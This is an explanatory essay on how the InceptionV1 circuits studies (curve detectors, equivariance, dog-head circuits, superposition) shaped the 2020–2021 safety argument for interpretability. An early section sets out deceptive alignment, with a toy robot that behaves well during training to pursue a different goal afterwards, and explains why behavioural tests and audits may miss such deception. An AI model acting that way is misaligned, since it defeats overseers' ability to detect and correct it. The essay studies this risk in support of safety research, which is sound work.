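# How findings about vision circuits shaped the AI safety argument for interpretability, 2020 to 2021

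## Why did AI safety researchers want to see inside neural networks?

Interpretability, which writers in 2020 and 2021 also called transparency, is the study of what happens inside a trained machine-learning model. It matters to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, because a neural network's behaviour gives limited information about how the network produces it. During those two years, a team at the AI company OpenAI published detailed studies of one image classifier, InceptionV1, and claimed that people could understand its parts one by one. Some safety researchers had already begun to argue that understanding what happens inside networks would make advanced AI less dangerous, and they took these studies as evidence.

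### Neurons, weights and training

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. InceptionV1 does this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories include about a hundred breeds of dog. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, arranged in layers between the photograph and the scores. Each neuron is a small calculation that multiplies outputs from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Activity in an earlier neuron raises the later neuron's sum if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

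*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the later-middle layers that detects cars. It responds when wheels appear at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows appear at the top.

A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights. Programmers choose the algorithm, usually gradient descent, and an objective function, which for a classifier measures how often and how badly it mislabels the training photographs. The algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. The resulting network sorts photographs well, but its weights are a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

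### Outer and inner alignment

This ignorance is tolerable in a classifier that occasionally mislabels a dog, but AI safety researchers worried about more capable systems that plan and act. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) separated two problems that such systems raise. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the trained model pursues that objective rather than a different one. Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later gave a test for outer alignment in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which is to imagine a model that really is trying to achieve the training objective and ask whether we would like that model.

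The 2019 paper uses "pursuing" an objective in a fairly strict sense. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally not optimisers either. Safety researchers therefore used InceptionV1, an image classifier, to test whether people could read a trained network at all, not as an example of the danger. The distinction between optimisers and other systems is also blurry. In a February 2021 interview on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define.

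The inner problem arises because training selects models by what they do. Hubinger and colleagues write this as

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, π_θ for the behaviour they produce, O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the objective inside the model. For simplicity, the second half assumes that the model pursues its own objective perfectly. Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on O_base. O_mesa affects that choice only through behaviour, so two models that behave identically on the training data get identical scores, whatever their internal objectives.

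The simplest way for this to go wrong is for the agent to learn a mistaken proxy. For example, programmers might train an agent to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, when every door in training happens to be red. An agent that aims for red things would then earn the same reward as one that aims for doors, so training would not correct it. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that aims for doors would still head for a door, while the other would navigate competently to a red object.

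A deceptively aligned model, by contrast, represents the training objective accurately and scores well on it as a means to something else. In the 2019 paper's toy example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can. The first two of the five episodes are training, and if the robot makes a wrong move in either, the training process replaces its objective with the intended one. Its weights stay fixed during the last three. The example assumes that the robot has all this information.

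If the robot goes to B during training, training corrects it and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, no correction comes, and it can reach B in each of the remaining three. A robot with the wrong objective therefore behaves perfectly until training ends. In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger stressed that such a model looks aligned because it is trying to look aligned.

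All this was hypothetical in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues presented it that way. They named three conditions that would have to hold. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. They distinguished whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and said it was unclear when training would favour a long-range objective.

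### Why behavioural tests were not enough

Testers have a fair chance of discovering that the maze agent has learned the wrong objective. If they suspect that it chases red things, they can build a maze with blue doors and watch. Thinking to test colour is harder, because a great many objectives fit any given set of training data. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if training reaches simple objectives more easily than complex ones, the effort needed to rule out every simpler rival grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended objective. This is a serious practical obstacle, but some situation will expose any rival that matters, and a model with a mistaken proxy does nothing to stop testers from finding it.

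The grid robot is a harder case because its record throughout training matches that of a robot that genuinely aims for A. Extending the trial from two episodes to two thousand would not distinguish them, because going to B in any one of those episodes would still win one visit, and waiting would still win three. In that calculation, any test that the model can identify as a test counts as more training. An evaluator who relies on behaviour alone would therefore need a test that the model mistakes for deployment.

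The argument applies in full only to a model that judges its situation well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still be corrected if it defects at the wrong time or tries to serve both objectives at once. Testing can therefore catch a model that deceives badly. But on their account, further training may make such a model either aligned or better at deception, and good test results are compatible with both.

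During the trial, though, the honest robot and the deceptive one still differ in what their weights encode. The definition of an optimiser in the 2019 paper is central to the argument because it makes whether a system is running a search, and towards what, a fact about its internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore considered a training process that would select models partly by their internal workings. They judged it out of reach, mainly because transparency methods were too limited. They also worried that whoever searched for problems would have to be better at searching than the model was at hiding.

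Hubinger argued for the same need on different grounds in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post about research he did at OpenAI with guidance from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He pointed out that a model may perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input once people are using it. Trying inputs one at a time will probably miss that input. He proposed training the model against an overseer's estimate of how likely it is to behave catastrophically, and he saw progress in transparency as key to making that work.

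The safety argument for interpretability is that interpretability research lowers the risk from advanced AI. It is a case for a line of research, unlike a "safety case" in engineering, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use. The limits of behavioural testing give researchers a reason to look inside neural networks, but they don't show that people can understand what is there. Somebody had to show that by examining a real network and making sense of its contents.

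### The argument on the Alignment Forum

The researcher most associated with that attempt was Chris Olah, who had spent five years at Google Brain and was known for DeepDream, a program that produces hallucinatory images by exaggerating what a vision network responds to. According to MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar* notice for his talk "Interpretability and Safety", he was leaving for OpenAI in October to start an interpretability team. Several of the safety uses already appear in the notice as questions about whether interpretability techniques can audit a network, find cases where it makes the right decision for bad reasons, let people give feedback on how it decides, or help them design better models.

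OpenAI called the new team Clarity. By April 2019 it appeared on a partial organisation chart of the company, alongside groups named Reflection, Foresight and Robustness, in slides by the OpenAI researcher Geoffrey Irving (Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*). Clarity's natural outlet was *Distill*, an online academic journal. Olah had founded it so that visual and explanatory work on machine learning, often with interactive diagrams, would have the same standing as a normal publication. Safety researchers mostly argued elsewhere, often on the Alignment Forum, a website where they post essays and comment on one another's.

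Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 1 November 2019, brought the two groups together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with broadly human-level abilities.) The post described four ways interpretability could help, in what Hubinger gave as Olah's order of importance. Auditing means inspecting a model with interpretability tools before deploying it, and starting again if the inspection finds something dangerous. Deliberate design means building systems from an understanding of why they work, instead of by trial and error, which the field had mostly relied on. Feedback on process means rewarding or penalising a model during training for how it reaches its answers as well as for the answers themselves. A microscope is a model that people train to make predictions and never use to act, so that they can learn from what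 they find inside it.

In the post, Hubinger limited the benefit of auditing to cases where the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, a condition that bears directly on the grid robot. An audit might well catch a mistaken proxy. But he expected the tools to be least dependable against deception, the failure that gave researchers their strongest reason to look inside.

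Hubinger warns at the start of the post that everything in it is his own interpretation of what Olah believes, and in places he adds opinions that he marks as his. Olah replied in the comments that the post was a "pretty accurate" description of his present views, but he declined much of the credit. He wrote that any ideas that seemed new to alignment researchers came from a separate community loosely gathered around *Distill*, and that his thinking was heavily influenced by the rest of Clarity and by friends at other institutions. He said that microscope AI drew on the work of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, and that his colleague Nick Cammarata had coined the term. He did not claim to represent the *Distill* community, and said some of its members would disagree with him, especially about safety and strategy.

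### From the keynote to the end of 2021

"Zoom In", the first essay in the published studies of InceptionV1, came out in *Distill* on 10 March 2020, four months after Hubinger's post, but its ideas had been circulating for longer. Olah had begun trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. On 21 October 2019, eleven days before the post, he gave a keynote in Vancouver at VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI. The programme of the host conference, IEEE VIS (2019), lists the talk as "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks".

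The safety argument was already on the Alignment Forum when the findings were published. The findings supported the argument but were hardly independent of it. A footnote in the 2019 post describes one of the team's unpublished results, that vision networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, another member of Clarity, said that the team was already working through "a fairly sophisticated vision model". The optimism that Hubinger reported came at least partly from work that his readers could not yet see. In March 2020, outsiders could examine some of this work for the first time, in the form of three claims about what networks contain and a set of worked examples.

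Hubinger posted a link to *Zoom In* on the day it appeared and recommended it as a big step towards the kind of field he had described in November, because its claims were concrete and testable. Of the eleven proposals in his overview of proposals for safe advanced AI, dated 29 May 2020, three have "transparency tools" in their names and a fourth is microscope AI. Filan was less convinced. When he reviewed the 2019 post after the first circuits work had come out, he found the research directions promising but thought the public evidence still left readers deferring to the researchers who were optimistic about them.

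The *Distill* series continued into 2021 with articles such as *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), which reverse-engineered one family of neurons from its weights. Forum discussion continued during the same year, from a January post called "Transparency and AGI safety" to November comments on a request for interpretability proposals by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By then Olah had moved to Anthropic, a new company. In the notes to its podcast interview with him, 80,000 Hours described the company as developing safety techniques while scaling up its models.

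## What did the InceptionV1 studies find, and how good was the evidence?

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, makes three main claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of a network, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the most detailed evidence concerns ten neurons.

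A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve at a particular angle. That part is often a single neuron, but the claim is about directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons' outputs are a₁ to aₙ, a direction is a list of coefficients v₁ to vₙ, and the strength of the feature is

v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ.

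A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, and in practice it often has fewer than a dozen features.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims "speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong. They also said that research on circuits could continue if universality were false, but not if the claims about features and circuits were.

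Researchers in 2020 disagreed about whether meaningful features existed in vision networks. Some took them for granted, while others suspected that the networks respond mostly to texture and that people had mislabeled neurons as "eye detectors" or "dog detectors". A neuron that responds to photographs of dog heads, for example, might be responding to a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Suggestive pictures could not settle the question, so the team spent months examining one unremarkable feature.

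### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve-detecting neurons sit in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study these neurons because almost everyone agreed that networks learn to detect edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

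*Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what makes the neurons fire (produce an output above zero), and three concern their weights.

The team began with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise one neuron's output. For these neurons it always produced curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded varied images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the output, so this is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire and don't just accompany whatever does. It is weaker evidence about how the neurons respond to ordinary photographs, which rarely look like these extreme images.

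The team used ImageNet images to study one neuron, 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The labels separated cleanly by activation. Strong responses came from clear curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Curves facing well away from the preferred orientation pushed the neuron's input sum furthest below zero.

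Strong responses, however, are rare. The neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Weak and silent cases are so much more common than strong ones that they seem to include most of the patches classed as curves. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, they multiplied each level of output by its frequency to estimate roughly how much that level influences the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's output.

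That is lower than the name "curve detector" suggests. The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Cammarata had started to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and when the team displayed which earlier features had driven the neuron, many patches he had not marked as curves turned out to contain faint ones. This explanation is plausible, but the display draws its pictures from features in the previous layer, which include simpler curve and line detectors, so it would probably tend to show curves whether or not the patch contained any. A second person's labels would have been a better check.

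Drawn curves avoid the problem of rarity because a program can generate any number of them at known angles and radii. The best of them drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on ImageNet. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines at the right angle produced a partial response, and the response grew as the team gradually rounded a sharp corner into an arc. But barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the output by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors "fragile and non-robust" and said they saw the same fragility in other families of neurons.

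For the fourth argument, the team gradually rotated photographs that made one of the neurons fire. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron with the next orientation took over. This is good evidence that the ten neurons are rotated versions of one detector. They don't cover the circle evenly, though. The published plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team attributed the gaps partly to other neurons in the layer that respond to curves in two orientations at once.

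Olah and colleagues concluded, fairly cautiously, that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that if anything else makes them fire, it must be rare or have a weaker effect.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

The case becomes much stronger once the weights come in, because they should explain why the neurons behave this way. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The connection from an earlier neuron to a later one is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. For later neuron j at position (x, y), the network computes

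s_j(x, y) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_(dx,dy) W_(i→j)(dx, dy) · a_i(x + dx, y + dy),

and passes on s_j with the usual cut-off at zero. Here a_i is the output of earlier neuron i, W_(i→j) is the grid that links the two neurons, dx and dy run over positions in that grid, and b_j is a constant.

The curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues showed the five-by-five grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights.

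Suppose the later neuron detects arches, curves like the top of a circle. When an arch appears in the right place, the early arch detector fires at several points along it. Each of those outputs is multiplied by a positive weight, so the sum is large. The weights from the early detector for bowls, which curve the opposite way, are negative along the curve, so a bowl lowers the sum and the arch neuron does not fire. In effect, the later neuron responds to small pieces of curve that run along the tangent at each point of its own curve.

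This wiring may also explain a difference the team had noticed between the layers. The earlier curve detectors respond weakly to curves 180 degrees away from their preferred orientation, but those in mixed3b do not. Negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation should remove that weak response.

The grid is a slight simplification, because the network performs the step in two stages, and the team multiplied the weights of both together and ignored the cut-off at zero between them. The team also did not understand the purpose of a long tail of smaller weights. They saw no sign of a second algorithm in that tail, but this is weaker evidence than an explanation of what those weights do.

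The remaining evidence from the original weights is how later layers use the curve detectors' outputs. Neurons in the next layer combine them into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. It would be odd for later layers to use the ten neurons as general-purpose curve detectors if those neurons were really responding to something else, such as clock faces (many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks).

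### How symmetry shortens the explanation

Even a small circuit contains a lot of numbers, and nobody could interpret them all separately. What made the curve circuit manageable is that most of it repeats. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described this repetition with a term from group theory. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

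f(g · x) = g · f(x),

so that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. Let f(x) be the list of the ten curve detectors' outputs at one point in an image. If someone rotates the image around that point by a tenth of a turn, the numbers in the list stay roughly the same but each moves along one place.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates both the earlier feature a and the later feature b by the same amount, then approximately

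W_(a→b) = W_(T(a)→T(b)),

with the grid itself rotated to match. Only the angle between the two features matters. If ten early detectors fed ten later ones, there would be a hundred grids to explain, but with perfect symmetry they would reduce to ten. The symmetry recurs at several stages between the pixels and the finished curve detectors, and over the whole circuit it cuts the amount to be explained by about 50 times. For a circuit of roughly 50,000 parameters, that leaves the equivalent of about a thousand.

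The symmetry is only approximate. Some families are missing rotated copies, and a neuron may be wired slightly differently from others in its family, so someone who explains the template and assumes the rest can miss these differences. Finding the families also takes a lot of work. The article acknowledges that the four curve detectors it uses to illustrate the pattern were chosen because their weights are unusually clean.

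Olah and colleagues also tried to check that they were not fooling themselves. They trained a new model, roughly inspired by InceptionV1, whose design forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. If curve detectors and similar families really were rotated copies of single features, a network with rotation built in ought to learn the same features. It did learn counterparts of the curve detectors, and of detectors for boundaries, small protrusions and the direction of fur. The researchers counted this as a successful prediction, which it was, within limits. Because the design guaranteed rotated families, the result is informative only about which features the model learned, and the researchers judged the resemblance themselves. They also had not tuned the model, and described its test accuracy as "abysmal".

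The saving is probably largest near the input. Families of rotated features are common in the early layers but less prominent in the middle of the network, where mirror-image pairs are more common. A mirror pair can at best halve the work, so the factor of 50 for curves is a poor guide to how compact an explanation of the later layers would be.

### Writing a curve detector by hand

The strongest test in the series was to rebuild the circuit. For *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata and colleagues, Olah wrote an artificial version of the curve detectors, setting the weights himself without looking at the originals. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 computer vision conference, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The first layers detect edges at different angles, the next ones combine these into lines and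 small curves, and the last ones combine the lines and small curves into the finished detectors.

When the team showed the copy and the original the same drawn curves, the artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This result is much harder to explain away than a persuasive diagram of weights. People can convince themselves of a wrong explanation by looking at weights, but neurons programmed from that explanation would most likely not have detected curves.

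"Without looking" here means that Olah didn't copy the network's numbers. He already knew the original circuit well when he wrote his own, since the article credits him with the earliest understanding of how lines and edges make up the curve neurons. The experiment therefore shows that he had extracted a working algorithm and could state it precisely. It is weaker evidence that the network uses that algorithm and nothing else, because several different programs could detect curves. Testing that still requires comparing the weights.

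The copy was also not robust to colour and texture, unlike the original. The original circuit detects curves in fur, in shadow or against a busy background, and such conditions are much of what makes curve detection difficult in real photographs. Cammarata had studied how the shape neurons gradually take in information about texture and colour from layer to layer, so the team had some idea of where this robustness comes from. But the compact explanation covers the geometry of curve detection better than it covers the rest, and the evidence for the geometry is about as good as anyone could ask of a first attempt.

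The same methods worked on a feature that nobody on the team had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. The paper notes that biologists had already discovered curve detectors in animals, so the team had reason to expect those in the network. Success with an unpredicted feature gives some reassurance that the methods don't find only what researchers expect.

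### Dog heads

There is less evidence for the later layers, which respond to objects, partly because test images of objects are harder to make. A program can quickly draw thousands of arcs, but varying a dog's head systematically requires a three-dimensional model of a dog.

It also becomes harder to say what a neuron detects. In the layer after mixed3b, one neuron looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. The team found from photographs that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, and decided that "tilted 3D circle" was a better description. *Curve Detectors* gives this as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Tests with drawn curves of known angle and radius would have exposed a wrong label for a curve detector, but for a neuron like this one, researchers have to decide which of several reasonable labels fits best.

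The most developed high-level example is the circuit for dog heads, which Hubinger had mentioned in a footnote to his 2019 post. The circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast. Later neurons respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues named this pattern "unioning over cases".

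The researchers were surprised that training had produced the two pathways. One set of neurons detects a head joined to a neck, and its positive weights from the head detectors lie only on the side where the head should be. This is more specific than checking for eyes, a snout and fur in any arrangement and facing any direction, which could partly succeed. More direct routes also bypass the two pathways, so the diagram does not show the whole mechanism.

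Feature visualisation helps to answer the suspicion about fur. For one supposed dog-head neuron, the image that activates it most combines a snout, eyes and fur in something like the layout of a head. The weights are further evidence, since they connect the neuron to detectors for those parts. According to Olah, when the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that face right. If the circuit diagram were made up, there would be no reason to expect errors specific to one direction.

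This is decent evidence, but it is one edit to one circuit. The series contains no evidence for the dog-head circuit comparable to the hand labels, drawn stimuli and rewritten circuit for curves. Olah and colleagues had promised an article that would analyse the dog-head circuit in depth and test their account by editing its weights, but it did not appear in the series. A reader could reasonably accept that the two pathways exist and still doubt how much of the network's recognition of dogs depends on them.

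### Cars spread over dog neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, could not be analysed this way at all. The team's standard example, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate images, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each has to serve 25 pairings of meanings.

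The car detector in *Zoom In*, which looks for windows above and wheels below, suggests how these neurons arise. In its own layer it responds to cars and little else. The next layer has no equivalent neuron, and the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for this spreading of one feature over many neurons that also carry other features. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture can't result from a failure to tell them apart.

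"Zoom In" suggested that superposition saves neurons, and the geometry makes this plausible. In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A network could use these extra directions to carry more features than it has neurons. For example, suppose a layer has two outputs, which for simplicity can be negative, and has to carry three features. Point the three features' directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a later neuron that measures along its direction gets 1. Neurons that measure along the other two directions get cos 120° = −½, which their cut-off turns into zero, so the network recovers all three values from two outputs. If two features are present at once, both at strength 1, each reads only 1 − ½ = ½. The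 scheme therefore works best for features that rarely appear together, such as cars and dogs, which are seldom both the subject of a photograph.

Superposition explains why the first claim in *Zoom In* is about directions rather than neurons. If features are directions, the cat and car neuron is not a counterexample, because its features may lie along other directions. But this also makes the claim harder to refute, since a neuron that makes sense counts as evidence for it, while the failure to make sense of one can be explained by the real feature being elsewhere in the layer. In 2020 the team only hoped to find a way to separate polysemantic neurons into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

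*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same early layers with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It found curve detectors missing from the well-known family, and it indicated that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent features people can understand. This supports the version of the claim that concerns directions. It also means that studying one neuron at a time had given researchers an incomplete account of the most closely studied family in the network.

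### Evidence from other models

Universality had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in models trained to recognise places instead of the objects in ImageNet.

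The team said a proper test would require characterising several features as carefully as the curve detectors, finding them in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Showing that neurons in two models tend to fire for the same photographs is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would do that while computing different things. The team planned three articles on curves, the last of them a comparison between models, but the series contains only the first two.

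The curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team had several possible explanations, none clearly better than the others. The same effect occurs in curve detectors from many models. There is also weak evidence of it in the brain, from a single neuron in a macaque's visual cortex. When another group ran a similar procedure on that neuron, one of the most effective images was a circle with lines protruding from it. Any competent vision system might need to detect curves, so finding curve detectors in many models proves little about the mechanism. A shared quirk with no obvious purpose is better evidence that different systems arrive at the same solution.

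However, Olah mentioned in his 2020 slides that some models, such as those trained by trial and error to play Atari games, seemed largely not to learn meaningful features. He listed when and why such features form as an open question. The similar features found across networks were all low-level, and those networks were all trained on photographs. Based on what the team had published, similar curve detectors across image classifiers were likely, similar dog-head circuits were a guess, and similarity across very different tasks was doubtful.

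### How much of the network had the team studied?

The clearest count is in the same slides, where the team judged that they understood "quite well" about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons, about 850 of the 3,000 were in those layers. The other 2,150 or so would be roughly a quarter of the nearly 9,000 neurons in the rest of the network.

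These figures date from 2020, so they are only a minimum for the end of 2021. The articles that followed mostly studied early families in more depth, or described ways of displaying weights and large-scale patterns in how layers are organised, and did not try to finish cataloguing the neurons. "Quite well" also covers a wide range of understanding. Cammarata and his co-authors expected the curve family to take a week, but it took them months. They added that the basics of a family are usually visible at a glance, and most of the 3,000 neurons were presumably studied at closer to that level. In the slides, Olah wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field.

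## Why did the findings suggest that trained networks can be understood in principle?

Olah thought that nobody yet understood a whole network, but he believed that people could with enough work. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he saw his belief that very strong interpretability is possible as one of the biggest differences between himself and many other people in AI safety.

Nobody set out the argument as a list of premises. Put together from the 2019 post, Olah's comments under it and *Zoom In*, it goes roughly like this:

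1. Researchers have understood some neurons in a real network, and some of the weights that connect them.
2. They did it with a repeatable method that takes a lot of effort but doesn't depend on luck.
3. The neurons they have not studied are similar enough for the same method to work.
4. Explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.
5. People could therefore turn the whole network into code that they can read, even if it is as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.
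6. Other trained networks are like InceptionV1 in these respects.

The vision studies are strong evidence that researchers have understood some neurons. Olah could write the weights for a set of curve detectors himself, which he probably could not have done without understanding the originals.

The evidence that the method doesn't depend on luck is also fairly good. The method worked on the high-low frequency detectors, which nobody had predicted, and the team applied it less thoroughly to thousands of other neurons. Finding the method took years. In a comment under *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that his first three or so years of trying to see inside networks involved many false starts, such as visualising very small networks, and that after DeepDream he needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool.

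Extending the method to the remaining neurons is extrapolation. The neurons that the team understood were not a random sample, since early vision was heavily over-represented. The team also knew that the remaining neurons included polysemantic ones, which it did not yet know how to take apart.

The idea that explanations of circuits can be combined to explain a whole network was even less secure. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a model's overall behaviour. They thought researchers could, with enough effort, break the broad statements down into narrow ones, but the published circuits covered only parts of the network. They also called their evidence for universality across networks anecdotal.

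### Turning a network into code

The comparison with the Linux kernel comes from an analogy, which Hubinger attributed to Olah, that treats interpretability as reverse compilation. Programmers write readable source code, with named variables and separate functions, and a compiler converts it into machine instructions that are very hard to follow. Reverse compilation turns those instructions back into readable code. Trained weights resemble the machine instructions, but nobody wrote source code for them, so researchers would have to produce it.

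Olah expected the result to be gigantic, but faithful to the network and understandable. He thought people could achieve this if they were willing to inspect every neuron. He contrasted this with much other interpretability research, which tries to approximate what a network does in particular cases. The Linux kernel is a helpful comparison because probably no one knows all of it, but a competent programmer can open one part and work out what it does.

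Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote a weekly newsletter about alignment, compared one part of the circuits method, labelling each neuron with its feature visualisation, to giving the variables in a program informative names. Once two neurons are labelled, a person can read the weights between them as a statement such as "a window above raises the car score".

Wei Dai, commenting on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, asked what it meant for code to be "faithful" to a network. If the code had to give exactly the same output as the network for every input, he didn't see how it could, since networks compute with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. If it only had to capture the important elements, he wasn't sure how that would work either. He suggested trying to reverse-compile a toy network of about 100 neurons as a test.

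Gabriel Goh replied, speaking for himself rather than Olah. He wrote that exact agreement is nearly impossible because computers round off their arithmetic. His working definition was that the readable version could replace the original without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could therefore round weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy, but an approximation that performed worse would not count. He also thought that people could understand numerical code perfectly well, and gave the example of SIFT, an algorithm that people designed to find distinctive points in images.

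This definition is useful because researchers can check it, but it is weaker than it seems, since two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Accuracy is also an average over test photographs, so a readable version could meet the definition while leaving out something that matters only on very rare inputs. Safety researchers wanted to look inside networks largely because of such inputs.

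Readable code would not automatically be safe. Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, called the idea of an understandable codebase the size of Linux breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful. But he added that a codebase is typically very hard to secure if its builders did not design it with security in mind.

Steven Byrnes, another commenter, distinguished understanding a particular trained model from understanding why one network design or training method works better than another. Reverse compilation would provide only the first. Olah gave an example of the difference. His team had found that InceptionV1's neurons for three-dimensional curvature all form together in one specific place, which suggested adding neurons there to improve the network's grasp of 3D shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added new layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much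 better results. Byrnes didn't see this as a great loss, because he thought understanding particular models was great for safety, whereas knowing how to design better ones would mostly make AI more capable.

### How safety researchers read the evidence

In March 2020, Hubinger recommended *Zoom In*, arguing that it gave other researchers something to build on. He wrote that once people accept that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, discovering another circuit becomes a legitimate scientific result, especially if the same circuits appear in many networks.

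Hubinger quoted a long passage in which Olah and colleagues discuss how to judge interpretability research. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to score each method, and others wanted studies of whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. Claims about small circuits suit this approach because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Hubinger's enthusiasm therefore didn't require the whole argument to be right, since a field can grow from testable claims even if some of them fail.

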